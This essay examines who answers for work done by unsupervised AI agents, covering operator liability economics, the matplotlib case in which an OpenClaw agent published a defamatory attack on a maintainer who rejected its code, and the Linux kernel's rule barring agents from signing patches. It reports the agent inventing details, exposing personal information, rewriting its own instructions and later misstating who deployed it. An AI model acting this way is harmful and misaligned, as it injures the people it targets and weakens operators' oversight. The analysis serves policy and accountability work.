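# Who attests to and answers for contributions made entirely by AI agents

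## What it takes for a person to stand behind an agent's work

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions toward a goal, often without anyone approving each step. Agents now contribute code to software projects, edit encyclopedias, publish posts and buy goods. The institutions that receive these contributions developed to deal with people. A software project expects to be able to question the author of faulty code, and a shop that ships an order expects somebody to owe it money. When an agent does the work and nobody checks it first, it is much less clear whom to question or who owes the money. The obvious candidate is the agent's operator, the person or organisation that sets the agent running and can stop it. But operators can be hard to find, may not know what their agents did overnight, and may have little money.

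### How an agent contributes with nobody present

An agent works in a loop. The model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the outcome goes back to the model, which plans again (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework for the Australian government). The software can hold the agent at checkpoints until a person approves, but the loop can run without these checkpoints.

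To set up a contribution that no human touches, the operator first writes a standing instruction. A typical one, in Anthropic's announcement *Introducing routines in Claude Code*, tells the company's coding agent to take the top bug from the tracker every night at 2am, attempt a fix, and open a draft pull request (a proposed code change that a project can review). The instruction runs on Anthropic's servers, either on a schedule or when an event triggers it, even if the operator's laptop is closed. Open-source agents offer much the same. According to the OpenClaw documentation page *Heartbeat migration*, that agent's first setup creates a "Proactive check" job that normally runs every 30 minutes. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a feature that sends the Hermes agent the same prompt again, as an ordinary user message, whenever it has been idle long enough. The agent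 also needs an account to act through, which may be the operator's or its own. Reid and colleagues describe agents in a long-running experiment called AI Village that built their own repository on the code-hosting site GitHub as a public point of contact and registered themselves in online directories of agents.

How much of an agent's work a person sees varies. At one end, a programmer uses the agent as a tool, asking it for a function and then reading, changing and submitting the result. Further along, the agent does the whole job and a person reviews the outcome before it takes effect. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that investigates an alert from monitoring software and drafts a fix, which the engineer on call reviews. At the far end, nobody reviews the work. In another Anthropic example, an agent reads a project's new issues every weeknight, labels them and assigns them to staff,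 who find the work already done in the morning. Unsupervised deployment means running an agent in this last way on other people's systems or projects.

An operator can configure the same product to sit anywhere on the scale. The middle is also hard to identify, because review only counts if the reviewer can understand the work and keep up with its volume. Reid and colleagues found that companies mostly use agents internally, on work whose output a person can review or a program can verify. Consumers have no compliance department and can approve their own use, whether they have accepted the risk or never thought about it. Many private individuals are therefore probably at the far end of the scale, which matters for the later question of who can pay.

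### Vouching, naming, permitting and paying

"Standing behind" an agent's work can mean any of four things, and a rule can ensure one without ensuring the others. A person can attest to the work by vouching for certain facts about it, be identifiable so that others can name them, authorise the work by giving permission, or answer for it by bearing the consequences.

The Developer Certificate of Origin, in which a programmer certifies the right to submit a piece of code, is an attestation. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) raise the possibility of a credential service that assures a website that a real person is responsible for an agent, without revealing which person. Such a service would only attest to a fact. It would not give the agent permission or offer to pay for any damage.

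Chan and colleagues define identity binding as verifying who a person or company is and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. They compare identification to a licence plate. If a thief crashes a stolen car, the police can trace the owner through the plate, but the owner never permitted the trip, vouches for nothing about it and will usually not have to pay. The link need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only for legal action. The named party also need not carry all the responsibility. A manager who reviewed the agent's actions and the company that employs its user might each bear a share.

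In Claude Code's scheduled tasks, the operator's name can easily be mistaken for an attestation. The agent's commits (its recorded code changes) and pull requests carry the operator's GitHub username, even though the operator may never have read the code. Anthropic states explicitly that a scheduled task starting proves only that an authorised session on the account stored the prompt earlier, and that the prompt cannot serve as approval or consent for what the agent does during the run.

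Authorising on its own is the easiest of the four to arrange. Anyone who starts an agent under a throwaway account has authorised it and done nothing else. This is roughly what happened in the matplotlib incident, where nobody could name the agent's operator.

The law has long held people answerable for acts they did not authorise. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the standard examples: parents may be liable for the wrongs of their children, and firms for those of their employees. A parent who told a child to keep away from the neighbour's greenhouse may still have to pay for the glass the child breaks. The neighbour must first find the parent, so holding someone answerable rarely works without a name. Public funds for the victims of car accidents come closer to a pure case of answering for an act without authorising it. When a driver cannot pay in full, the fund pays the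 rest, so the victim is compensated and the driver bears none of the extra cost.

Reid and colleagues want each agent to have a responsible party that is both "identifiable and answerable". These two requirements deter directly. Attestation and authorisation help by supplying evidence, because it is easier to sanction someone for signing a false statement than for failing to check and signing nothing.

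### When an operator skips supervision

Deterrence here means the effect of a rule on the choice to run an agent unsupervised. An operator who weighs only money will skip supervision when

*cost saved > chance of identification × chance of a sanction once identified × size of the sanction.*

The reasoning goes back to the economist Gary Becker, whose *Crime and Punishment* (1968) treated lawbreaking as an ordinary choice. In his account, a person breaks the law when the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Becker used a single probability, that of conviction. Splitting it in two is useful for agents because finding the operator is often the hard part.

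Some made-up numbers show how the test behaves. Suppose that reviewing an agent's work for a month would take $400 of somebody's time.

| Illustrative case | Identified | Sanctioned once identified | Operator stands to lose | Expected sanction | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to trace | 5% | 20% | $20,000 | $200 | Skips review |
| Easier to trace | 50% | 20% | $20,000 | $2,000 | Reviews |
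| Easier to trace, little money | 50% | 20% | $1,000 | $100 | Skips review |

With a $20,000 sanction, the operator changes course once the chance of identification passes 10%. That low threshold explains the appeal of schemes that attach names to agents. But the probability also has to cover whether the agent did something sanctionable, whether somebody thought it worth pursuing, and whether a court or a project then acted. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, points out that when the harm is smaller than the cost of suing, no one sues, even if a trivial precaution would have prevented it. A maintainer (a person who decides what a software project accepts) who loses an afternoon to a worthless pull request is in this position. For harms of that size, the chance of a legal sanction is close to zero, and a perfect identity system would not raise it.

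The table also assumes that review removes the whole risk of a sanction, but that depends on the legal rule. Under a negligence rule, injurers pay only if they took less care than the law requires. Under strict liability, they pay for any harm they cause. Suppose a 15% chance of identification makes the expected sanction $600, and review costs $400 and halves the chance of harm. If review counts as due care under a negligence rule, it saves the operator the full $600 and is worth the cost. Under strict liability it saves only $300, so the operator skips it. Negligence loses this advantage if operators can avoid liability by showing that the harm would have happened anyway, for instance because a human reviewer would also have missed the bug. They are then liable only for the half of the harm that review would have prevented, so review again saves only $300. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing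 Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, prove the general version of this for injurers who may never reach court.

For an operator who is neutral about risk, deterrence depends only on the probability of a penalty multiplied by its size, so a 1% chance of losing $20,000 deters exactly as much as a certain loss of $200. People with experience in the courts have long believed that certainty deters more than severity. Becker cites two studies from the 1960s, using state data on seven felonies, in which the probability of conviction usually had the larger effect. In Becker's model, that pattern implies that offenders like risk. Because felonies such as robbery are very different from unreviewed pull requests, this is weak support for putting identification ahead of bigger fines.

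Nobody literally does this sum before starting an agent, and Becker did not require it. He rejected the assumption of perfect knowledge and "lightning-fast calculation". But an operator must have some sense that a sanction exists. Reid and colleagues describe consumers who adopt an agent without considering the risk at all, and these consumers will not respond to a change in any of the three numbers.

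### Operators who cannot pay

If the only problem is that operators escape liability, the standard remedy is to raise damages. Shavell explains that when injurers face liability with probability *q*, courts can multiply damages by 1/*q* so that the expected payment again equals the harm. In the first row of the table, the combined chance of liability is 1%, so a harm of $20,000 would call for damages of $2 million, which few private individuals have.

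This is the judgment-proof problem, which Shavell worked out formally. Someone with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because that is all they can lose. Such people take up risky activities too readily and take too little care when doing them. They also have little reason to insure, because seven-tenths of the premium for full $100,000 cover would go toward losses they would never have borne.

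In the third row of the table, the operator has only $1,000, so it makes no difference to them whether the nominal sanction is $20,000 or $2 million. Even certain identification raises their expected loss only to $200. Review would be worth its cost only if the combined chance of identification and sanction reached 40%.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that poverty and anonymity weaken an operator's incentive to prevent harm in different ways. Anonymity reduces expected liability by the same proportion for every harm, while poverty caps liability at what the operator can pay. A traceable operator with $1,000 has full reason to prevent a $500 harm, but no financial reason to stop a $5,000 harm from growing into a $50,000 one. Better identification therefore helps most with small and medium harms, and rare disasters need a different remedy.

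Each remedy Shavell considers has drawbacks. Compulsory insurance makes the operator pay for expected harm in advance, but it improves care only if the insurer can see how carefully the operator supervises. Otherwise, a fully insured operator has less reason to be careful than an uninsured one. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that minimum asset requirements can shut out people with few assets who ought to be allowed to take part. Extending liability to a third party helps to the extent that this party has money at stake and can control the injurer. Criminal penalties reach people who have nothing to lose but their liberty, but at considerable public expense.

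Insurance and asset requirements also need a point at which someone can check that people meet them, such as car registration. A person who runs an open-source agent on a home computer doesn't go through any such check.

### Stopping the act or punishing it

Fines and damages are imposed after an act. Other rules stop the act from taking effect in the first place. For example, a project can decline to merge any code that a human has not reviewed, or a website can refuse automated accounts that lack prior approval. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four considerations for choosing between the two approaches: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay, whether they might never be sued, and what each approach costs to run.

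For unsupervised agents, the second and third considerations favour rules that apply beforehand. A gate works just as well against an operator who is anonymous and has no money, because a contribution that never takes effect gains the operator nothing. Cost favours neither approach as clearly. Liability costs nothing to administer until something goes wrong, but then it is expensive. Shavell cites estimates of a dollar or more in administrative costs for every dollar that reaches a victim. A gate adds a cost to every contribution, including the good ones. On a volunteer project, it can also shift work to the maintainers, with the operator saving $400 by leaving the review to them.

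The main weakness of screening contributions before accepting them is that maintainers know too little. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that regulation falls short because regulators know too little about the risk, that liability falls short because injurers escape it or cannot pay, and that society generally does better using both. Maintainers face a version of the regulator's problem. They can read the code but cannot see whether anyone else read it first, so a rule that requires contributors to review their agents' work relies on the contributor's word. If the contributor lies, the project can only punish them afterwards, usually by banning the account. Reid and colleagues note that an agent in an open environment can return under another identity, in which case the ban does little more than make its operator open a new account.

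## The matplotlib incident: an agent whose operator could not be named

Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. It is downloaded about 130 million times a month and maintained by volunteers. By early 2026 they were getting so many poor contributions written with AI that they required any new code to have a human behind it who could demonstrate an understanding of the change. In February one of the volunteers, Scott Shambaugh, rejected an AI agent's code, and the agent published an attack on his character. Most of the public record is four blog posts, beginning with Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, so the main source on the case is also the person the agent attacked.

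### Rejection, attack and apology

A GitHub account called crabby-rathbun sent matplotlib a pull request on 10 February that promised a speed-up of about 36%, according to NDTV's *AI bot tries to publicly shame developer after its code gets rejected*. The account went by the name MJ Rathbun, and its website described it as an agent running on OpenClaw. It had picked a task that the maintainers set aside for newcomers. Shambaugh, a maintainer, had found the possible speed-up himself and had spent longer writing up the task than the fix would have taken, so that a beginner could learn from it. He closed the pull request, explaining that the task was for human contributors.

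The agent replied with a link to its own blog and the words "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib", which Willison (2026) quotes. In the linked post of about 1,100 words, the agent went through Shambaugh's past contributions and accused him of hypocrisy because matplotlib had accepted a 25% speed-up from him. It speculated that he felt threatened and was guarding a fiefdom, presented invented details as fact, and used personal information it had found elsewhere on the web. About a day later it posted an apology. Mossdorf reports in *WTF* that the agent wrote that it had crossed a line and would read project guidelines more carefully in future. It left the attack online and kept sending code to other projects.

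The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile and too dependent on the machine to be worth having, so they would not have merged the code whoever had submitted it. By then, people had already read the post. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog.

Ars Technica, a technology news site, then covered the story using quotations attributed to Shambaugh that a reporter's AI tool had made up. The site retracted the article, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. Shambaugh regards this as accountability working properly, since readers knew whom to blame and could press the site to earn back their trust. Readers could not do this with the attack post because nobody could name the agent's operator.

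Shambaugh asked whoever ran the agent to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred, because he wanted to know which model it used and how they had configured it. To screen out impostors, he asked claimants to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would prove that the sender controlled the account without revealing who they were. Six days after the attack, the operator published a statement but stayed anonymous. The account became inactive after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep the account visible as a record.

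### What the operator had set up

OpenClaw is free software that people run on their own computers with whichever commercial or open-source models they choose. Nobody has to register to use it. A text file called SOUL.md describes the model's character. The default version includes advice such as "have opinions" and "be resourceful before asking", along with an invitation to update the file as the agent learns. An agent can therefore rewrite part of its own instructions and act on the new version in later sessions.

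The operator published MJ Rathbun's soul file, and Shambaugh reproduced it. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to hold strong opinions, push back against humans who tried to intimidate it, and champion free speech. Its only limits were two short sentences, one against being obnoxious and one against leaking private information, and everything else was "fair game". Shambaugh found the file remarkable mainly for how tame it was. Getting a model to misbehave usually requires elaborate tricks to get around its safety training, but this file contained no such tricks and no instructions to harm anybody.

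The operator described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They ran it in a virtual machine, isolated from their own files, and gave it its own accounts. They told it to find bugs in scientific projects, fix them and open pull requests. They also told it to set its own timed reminders to look for projects, check for mentions and reply to comments, and to blog often so that they could read the blog instead of receiving messages.

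After that, the operator wrote five to ten words at a time. When the agent reported a comment on a pull request, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's questions had in effect been a checkpoint, and the operator told it to stop asking. When it reported the bad reaction to the attack post, the operator told it to "act more professional". The operator said they had neither ordered the post nor read it before it went up. They did not explain why they left the agent running for six more days.

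The operator also switched between models from several providers, so a provider checking its own records for abuse would have seen only part of what the agent was doing. No company could switch the agent off centrally, because the software ran on the operator's machine.

### How far a person directed the post

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI or manually prompted a chatbot for it.

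Much of the case for autonomy comes from the agent's activity on GitHub. After Shambaugh appealed for help, a reader named Robert Lehmann showed him how to extract the records. They show the account active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack came 8 hours in, and the original pull request and the apology fall within the same period. The agent researched and wrote posts of about 1,000 words back to back, faster than a person could. Its prose has the marks of AI writing. The operator's statement, by contrast, is rambling and misspelled, and it has the curly apostrophes of a word processor where the agent's posts have straight ones. Shambaugh adds that a troll would probably not have apologised and stopped after a single attack.

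Within the 75%, Shambaugh leaves open who made the soul file so combative. The misspelt lines look human, and others read like AI. The operator claimed not to know when the lines about standing firm and free speech had entered the file, and said that the agent had spent time early on absorbing content from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. But the file also told the agent to inform its user of any change, and the operator had a reason to play down their part. His best guess is that the operator planted some lines and the agent added others.

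The case for a directed attack rests mostly on how little anyone can verify. The operator is anonymous, may have invented the statement and the soul file, and could have messaged the agent at any point in the 59 hours. They waited six days and then apologised half-heartedly. The excitement about OpenClaw also gave people a motive to pass off their own actions as a machine's. Someone launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within an hour or two of the story spreading, though Shambaugh thinks this was probably an outsider trying to profit. For the 5% case, he notes that no attack of this kind had happened before, and cites an estimate from Tsinghua University that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook.

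The activity records are good evidence against that last possibility. They are much less help in telling the other two apart, because a one-line order from the operator in the seventh hour would have left the same trace on GitHub as no order at all. Willison pointed out early on that an OpenClaw agent might well do this unprompted, but that an operator could also easily prompt one to do it while keeping full control. The operator's messages to the agent and the edit history of the soul file might settle the matter, but the operator would have held both and, with blame at stake, could have withheld or altered them. Shambaugh asked for the file's history and received only one version of the file. His odds are a careful judgement from partial evidence, and someone else could reasonably put the 20% higher.

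### What does not depend on the answer

Shambaugh argues that whether the operator directed the agent matters little to everyone else. Either a person can now order targeted harassment easily and without being traced, or poorly supervised agents can produce it by themselves. On the pull request, he told the agent that whoever had deployed it was responsible for its conduct, though he did not know how involved the operator had been.

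That position holds up well, because the operator made a choice in both versions. In the first they let software publish without supervision, and in the second they ordered the attack. Making responsibility depend on proof of direction would also cause a practical problem. If operators could escape responsibility by showing that the agent had acted alone, any operator would have reason to claim this, and the victim would need the operator's records to prove otherwise.

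The difference matters more for choosing a remedy. If the agent acted alone, an operator who read the post before publication could have stopped it in a few minutes, so a duty to review would have prevented the harm. If the operator wanted the attack, they would have been reviewing their own attack, and only the prospect of being caught would have helped. The difference also affects how severe a sanction should be, since most people would punish deliberate harassment more heavily than neglect, and courts would also consider fault in a defamation or negligence case.

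Whether such attacks are deliberate or accidental also affects how many to expect. Deliberate attacks require somebody with a grudge, although Shambaugh notes that one person with a hundred agents could reach thousands of victims. Accidental attacks require only a large number of carelessly configured agents, and this agent's configuration was not unusual.

### GitHub's rule on machine accounts

GitHub already had a rule on machine accounts at the time of the incident, and Open Source For You's *GitHub Machine Accounts In Spotlight After AI Agent Shames Project Maintainer* linked it to the case. GitHub's current terms of service, which took effect two and a half months after the incident, on 27 April 2026, include the rule "You must be a human to create an Account" and forbid bots to register. They allow a machine account, used only for automated tasks, if an individual human sets it up,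 accepts the terms on its behalf, provides a valid email address and takes responsibility for its actions. Several people may direct such an account, but "the owner of the Account is ultimately responsible for the machine's actions".

GitHub's definition of a user covers anyone who directs the use of an account, so an operator would be bound even if the agent had broken the rules by registering the account itself. Users are also responsible for their content and for any harm resulting from it. Under these terms, MJ Rathbun's operator was responsible for the post, however it came about.

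Yet the rule did not reveal the operator's name. A person opening a free account must supply a working email address but not their real name. GitHub asks for more only when someone pays or signs up on behalf of a company. A machine account's owner can therefore comply with every requirement and remain unknown even to GitHub. Each person may have only one free machine account, but that limit is hard to enforce against someone with several email addresses.

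GitHub holds some information that could help to find an owner, but it does not give this to other users. GitHub's *2016 Transparency Report* explains that the company discloses a name, an email address or an IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) in response to a subpoena. No judge has to review a subpoena, and parties to a civil lawsuit can use one. The Desk (2023) reports that Twitter sent GitHub a copyright complaint about an anonymous account, FreeSpeechEnthusiast, and then applied for a subpoena. A federal court clerk signed it, and GitHub had until 3 April to turn over any names, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses it had.

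Few private litigants subpoenaed GitHub for user data, at least in the years before agents. Of the 114 subpoenas counted in GitHub's *2019 Transparency Report* (2020), 106 were criminal and only 8 civil. Shambaugh had no copyright complaint, so he would probably have had to sue an unnamed defendant before he could subpoena GitHub. Under its *Guidelines for Legal Requests of User Data*, GitHub notifies the affected user unless the law or a court forbids it, which would have warned the operator. There is no public sign that Shambaugh tried, and if he had, he might have received only a throwaway email address and the IP address of a rented server.

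GitHub bans defamatory content, harassment and "automated inauthentic activity", and it keeps full discretion to remove content or to suspend or close an account. It also hosted the agent's blog, so these powers covered the attack post. But the operator lost at most the use of a free account, which was still active days after the attack and fell silent after Shambaugh had asked the operator to stop. Shambaugh had told the agent that such personal attacks would normally bring an immediate ban from the project, but that he was holding off to see how an unprecedented situation developed.

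### Correcting the agent afterwards

While the operator was still silent, the agent posted a defence of them, which Shambaugh quotes. It wrote that its instructions to work things out with maintainers and stop wasting effort on arguments had come only after the incident. It argued that a boss who says "don't do that again" afterwards bears less responsibility than one who urged restraint beforehand. It added that a boss can warn or dismiss an employee, but an operator can do little to an agent except add a note to its prompt.

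Shambaugh thought the comment was confused and advised against reading much into it. In the same exchange, the agent claimed that it had deployed itself and given itself the instructions. A real operator could easily make the same claim, so it is worth testing.

The comparison of the two bosses seems the wrong way round. Warning an employee in advance is a way of taking care, while correcting them afterwards cannot undo what has happened. The most charitable reading is that a boss who gave a warning must have foreseen the danger, and so has less excuse when it comes about. On that view, operators would do best never to think about what their agents might do, and a rule on unsupervised agents ought to discourage that habit.

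Reducing the sanction for operators who later correct the agent would also weaken deterrence. In the earlier made-up case, a month's review costs $400 and an operator who skips it faces an expected sanction of $600. If courts halved the sanction for anyone who corrected the agent afterwards, the expected sanction would fall to $300, less than the cost of the review. The operator would skip the review, wait for complaints and send a correction, which costs nothing.

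The claim that operators have little control is wrong, because an operator can stop the agent, take away its accounts, rewrite its soul file or require approval before it posts. No employer has that much power over an employee. An employee also carries part of the risk, since they can be sued or dismissed, whereas an agent has no money or career to lose. If anything, the operator bears a larger share of the blame than a boss would.

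What an operator does after a post goes up should still affect how much they answer for the harm that follows. An operator who took the post down within the hour and switched the agent off would have spared Shambaugh most of what followed, and a court or a project could fairly give them credit for that. MJ Rathbun's operator sent a remark about professionalism, left the post online and kept the agent running.

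### Would anything have deterred this operator?

Shambaugh called for policy on identifying AI agents, operator liability and traceable ownership, and for platforms to be required to enforce it. He added that safety filters at the big AI companies would not help with open-source models on personal computers. Legal scholars have since made similar proposals. The law article *How to Count AIs* treats "thin" identification, which ties every action of an AI to some human principal, as one of two kinds of identity that the law needs. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) reproduces the abstract of another article, which tests five liability doctrines on agents with no identifiable developer or deployer and finds that all five fail because there is no one to hold responsible. It proposes a remedy based on the rules for aircraft, ships and motor carriers, including registration, verified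 identity, proof that the owner can pay, and a power to suspend. In June 2026, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* still listed the deployer of the matplotlib agent as unknown.

Supervising the agent would have meant reading its posts and pull requests before they went out, perhaps a few hours of work a week. The operator expected almost no penalty for skipping this work, predicting in the statement that at worst maintainers would close a pull request and block the account. The consequences for the operator were about as light as predicted.

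The operator had thought about what the agent might do to them, so they walled it off from their own files and gave it separate accounts. They took no precautions against harm to strangers, as the deterrence test predicts for someone who does not expect to be caught. Their precautions for themselves also suggest that a credible threat of liability might have worked on this person, who was evidently able to plan around a risk.

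Such a threat would need more than a name. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and background but didn't publish them because he did not want a witch hunt. From the start, he had also offered anonymity in exchange for information. Even if GitHub had held a verified name, someone would still have had to want it and have a sanction worth imposing. Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* supposes that if agents began to develop or sit actuarial exams, the actuaries behind them would soon be found and disciplined. Those actuaries could lose a qualification that took years of exams to earn, whereas someone who loses a free GitHub account can replace it in a few minutes.

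The maintainers applied matplotlib's own rule and closed the pull request, so the operator got no code into the library. But a project can only refuse what people send to it, and the agent published the attack on its own blog, where it needed nobody's approval.

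## The Linux kernel: only a human may sign off

The Linux kernel is the core of the Linux operating system. Thousands of people submit patches (proposed changes, sent as text), mostly by email, and many never meet the maintainers who accept their work. Since 2004, contributors have signed each patch to certify that they have the right to submit it. When AI agents began writing patches, the kernel's developers kept this system and ruled that only a human could sign.

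### Signing off on a patch

The practice grew out of a lawsuit. In 2003 the SCO Group, a software company that claimed to own the Unix operating system, sued IBM, alleging that it had put Unix code into Linux. SCO later claimed other parts of Linux, including code that Linus Torvalds, who started the project, had written over a decade earlier. Developers refuted these claims partly by searching mailing-list archives from 1992. In May 2004 Torvalds proposed an easier way to show where code came from, in a post to the kernel's mailing list titled *Explicitly documenting patch submission*.

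Under this proposal, a contributor ends a patch's description with a line that begins "Signed-off-by:" and gives their name and email address. Anyone who passes the patch on adds a line of their own. Most patches reached Torvalds through the maintainers of particular parts of the kernel, and he often didn't know the original author. He trusted a patch because he knew the maintainer who had sent it, who could in turn trust whoever had sent it to them. Torvalds called this a chain of trust, in which each person knows the "next hop" but not necessarily the whole route. When a bug turned up, he preferred to see the maintainer's name, since the author might have left long ago.

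He explained that digital signatures were a separate matter: "This is not about proving authorship - it's about documenting the process." A sign-off is plain text that anyone can type. Git, the program that kernel developers use to record changes, can add one automatically from the name stored in its settings. An agent on its operator's computer can use this option to produce a correctly formatted sign-off that the operator has never seen. The kernel's checking script warns when the line is missing, but it can't identify who added it.

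### Testing the certificate on an agent's patch

A contributor who signs off certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). Torvalds's first version had clauses (a) to (c), and the current version, 1.1, adds (d). A signer must be able to certify one of the first three and must also accept (d). Suppose an agent finds a driver bug overnight and writes both the fix and its description, and the operator signs off in the morning without reading either.

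Clause (a) covers a contribution "created in whole or in part by me" that the signer has the right to submit under the file's open-source licence. This operator created nothing except perhaps a standing instruction to look for bugs. They could argue that the agent was a tool, and that programmers still create their programs even though a compiler translates their code into machine instructions. But a programmer decides what the code should do before compiling it, whereas this operator didn't know the bug existed.

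Clause (b) covers work that builds on earlier work which, "to the best of my knowledge", has a suitable open-source licence. It has the same difficulty as (a), because it assumes that the signer created the modifications at least in part. Otherwise it seems a better fit, since the fix modifies an existing kernel file, and the kernel's licence, version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), lets anyone modify it. The words "to the best of my knowledge" also favour people who don't look, because an operator who never read the patch wouldn't know if the model had reproduced a passage of some company's private code.

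Clause (c) covers a patch that the signer has not modified and received directly from "some other person" who had certified it. Maintainers rely on this clause to pass on code they didn't write. An agent's operator cannot rely on it for the agent's patch, because an agent is not a person and may not certify anything. A maintainer who receives the patch from the operator can, because the operator is a person and has signed. Even if the operator's certification was false, everyone after them can still sign in good faith.

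Under clause (d), the signer accepts that the contribution and sign-off are public, and that the project may keep the record indefinitely, including any personal information in it. An operator can agree to these terms regardless of who wrote the code. If the agent added the sign-off on its own, the operator has not agreed to them, although the law on electronic agents might still bind the operator.

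The unread patch therefore fails, narrowly, on a plain reading of the certificate. None of the four clauses requires the signer to have read the code, so an operator who renamed one variable could claim to have created the patch "in part" without knowing what it did.

### Copyright in code with no human author

Clause (a) also requires a right to submit the code under an open-source licence, which raises the question of whether anyone owns it. In the United States, copyright protects only works with a human author. When the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with an AI system as its sole author, the US Copyright Office refused. In March 2025, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal, holding that the Copyright Act requires a human author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. Because Thaler had listed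 no human author, the courts didn't have to decide how much a person must contribute to a work made with AI for copyright to protect it.

The Copyright Office addressed that harder question in January 2025, in part two of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. It concluded that, with the technology then available, prompts alone did not give users enough control over the output to make them its authors. A person can still hold copyright in their own writing that remains perceptible in the output, in a creative arrangement of the material, or in sufficiently creative changes to it. The Office judges this case by case, and its views do not bind the courts.

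The overnight driver fix would very probably have no copyright under this approach. The operator could still submit it, since unowned code requires no one's permission, but the lack of copyright would weaken the licence. The GPL lets companies distribute modified versions of the kernel only if they also provide the source code, and copyright holders can sue those that don't. Nobody can bring that suit over code that has no copyright holder.

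LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a post on a personal blog, argues that if nobody can tell which parts of the kernel came from AI, nobody will be able to claim US copyright in it, and companies will be free to close off Linux. It relies on Copyright Office guidance that people registering a work should identify the parts that AI generated. But that guidance concerns registration, and human authors keep their rights in what they wrote. The kernel contains decades of human-written code, which a company would have to replace before it could ignore the GPL. The worry makes more sense for a new driver written entirely by an agent. A lawsuit over that file might depend on what a human had contributed, and there may be no record of it.

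The opposite danger is that somebody does own the code. If a model reproduces a copyrighted passage and kernel maintainers accept it, the owner could sue, putting the project in another dispute like the one with SCO.

### The debate of 2025

In June 2025 the kernel developer Sasha Levin told a conference that he had used a large language model (LLM) to generate a kernel patch. The disclosure surprised even the maintainer who had accepted the patch, according to Jonathan Corbet (2025) in *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development*. Corbet maintains the kernel's documentation and reports on the project for the news site LWN. Levin then proposed configuration files for coding assistants, with guidelines under which an LLM should not add a sign-off.

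Vlastimil Babka called this premature. He feared that contributors would take the files as official acceptance of AI-written code and assume that the configuration handled everything. Lorenzo Stoakes also wanted a policy first. Al Viro described the tools as "a force multiplier" for people who had for years been sending in machine-generated patches they didn't understand. Kees Cook argued that a ban would be "not useful, realistic, nor enforceable", although the QEMU project, which makes a hardware emulator, had adopted one after interpreting the same certificate the opposite way.

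Michal Hocko asked how maintainers were supposed to know whether a model's output contained copyrighted material. Levin replied that the submitter's sign-off was meant to address this. Corbet was not entirely convinced, since submitters are unlikely to know more about the origin of the code than maintainers do. He seems right, because a model does not come with a list of the code behind each answer. An operator who carefully read every line could still fail to recognise a copied function, so the signer certifies the code's origin without being able to know it.

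Other developers defended sign-off on different grounds. Viro said "there must be somebody able to handle active questioning" about any patch, whatever its origin. Steve Rostedt suggested documenting that a sign-off also means the submitter understands the code and can fix problems with it. This gives sign-off a purpose even if the copyright problem stays unsolved. A maintainer may need to know why a fix takes a lock in one place and not in another, and a person can promise to answer that without knowing anything about a model's training data. If a copyright claim arises, a named person can at least explain how they produced the patch, which is nearly all Torvalds was asking for in 2004.

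David Hildenbrand saw a weakness in this defence, worrying that contributors would simply pass his questions to the tool that had written the patch. An agent can also answer without the contributor's help. MJ Rathbun replied to comments on its own pull requests because its operator had told it to. A good answer by email is therefore weak evidence that a person understands the code. Six months before the matplotlib incident, Levin had also reassured his colleagues that "AI doesn't send patches on its own - humans do".

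### From consensus to rule

At their annual summit in December 2025, the kernel's leading maintainers agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Levin offered to write this down but did not commit to enforcing it.

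Levin first submitted the rules as an addition to the kernel's README, in a patch titled *README: add AI Coding Assistants section*. Corbet suggested a separate document, with a line in the README telling AI tools to follow it. He accepted the new version a couple of weeks later with the comment "Nobody screamed". Torvalds merged it on 10 February 2026, according to the file's *History log*.

The central rule of *AI Coding Assistants*, in the Linux 7.0 kernel documentation, is that "AI agents MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags." The human submitter must review all AI-generated code, check that it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for the contribution. These duties go well beyond those in the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). An operator who signs a patch without reading it now breaks a written rule, even if they made a trivial edit first, such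 as renaming a variable. But the document doesn't ban purely machine-generated work, so an agent may write the whole patch as long as a human reviews and signs it.

By September 2026, developers had added a nine-step procedure for assistants that find and fix bugs. For any nontrivial bug, the assistant must try to reproduce it. It then writes a fix, tests it and discloses anything it could not test, because maintainers were wasting too much time on unverified reports. In the last step, it leaves the result for a human to review, and "the assistant must never send anything itself".

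The current documentation also contains that prohibition. The Linux 7.0 text barred agents from signing but had no rule about who could send a contribution. The new wording is part of the bug-fixing procedure and doesn't expressly cover an agent that writes a new feature, but the general duty of human review and sign-off has much the same effect in that case.

Much of this document is meant for software to read. An agent that loads the instructions will probably prepare a patch without sending it. But the instructions offer little protection against an operator who tells the agent to send the patch anyway, and they have no effect on an agent that never opens the file.

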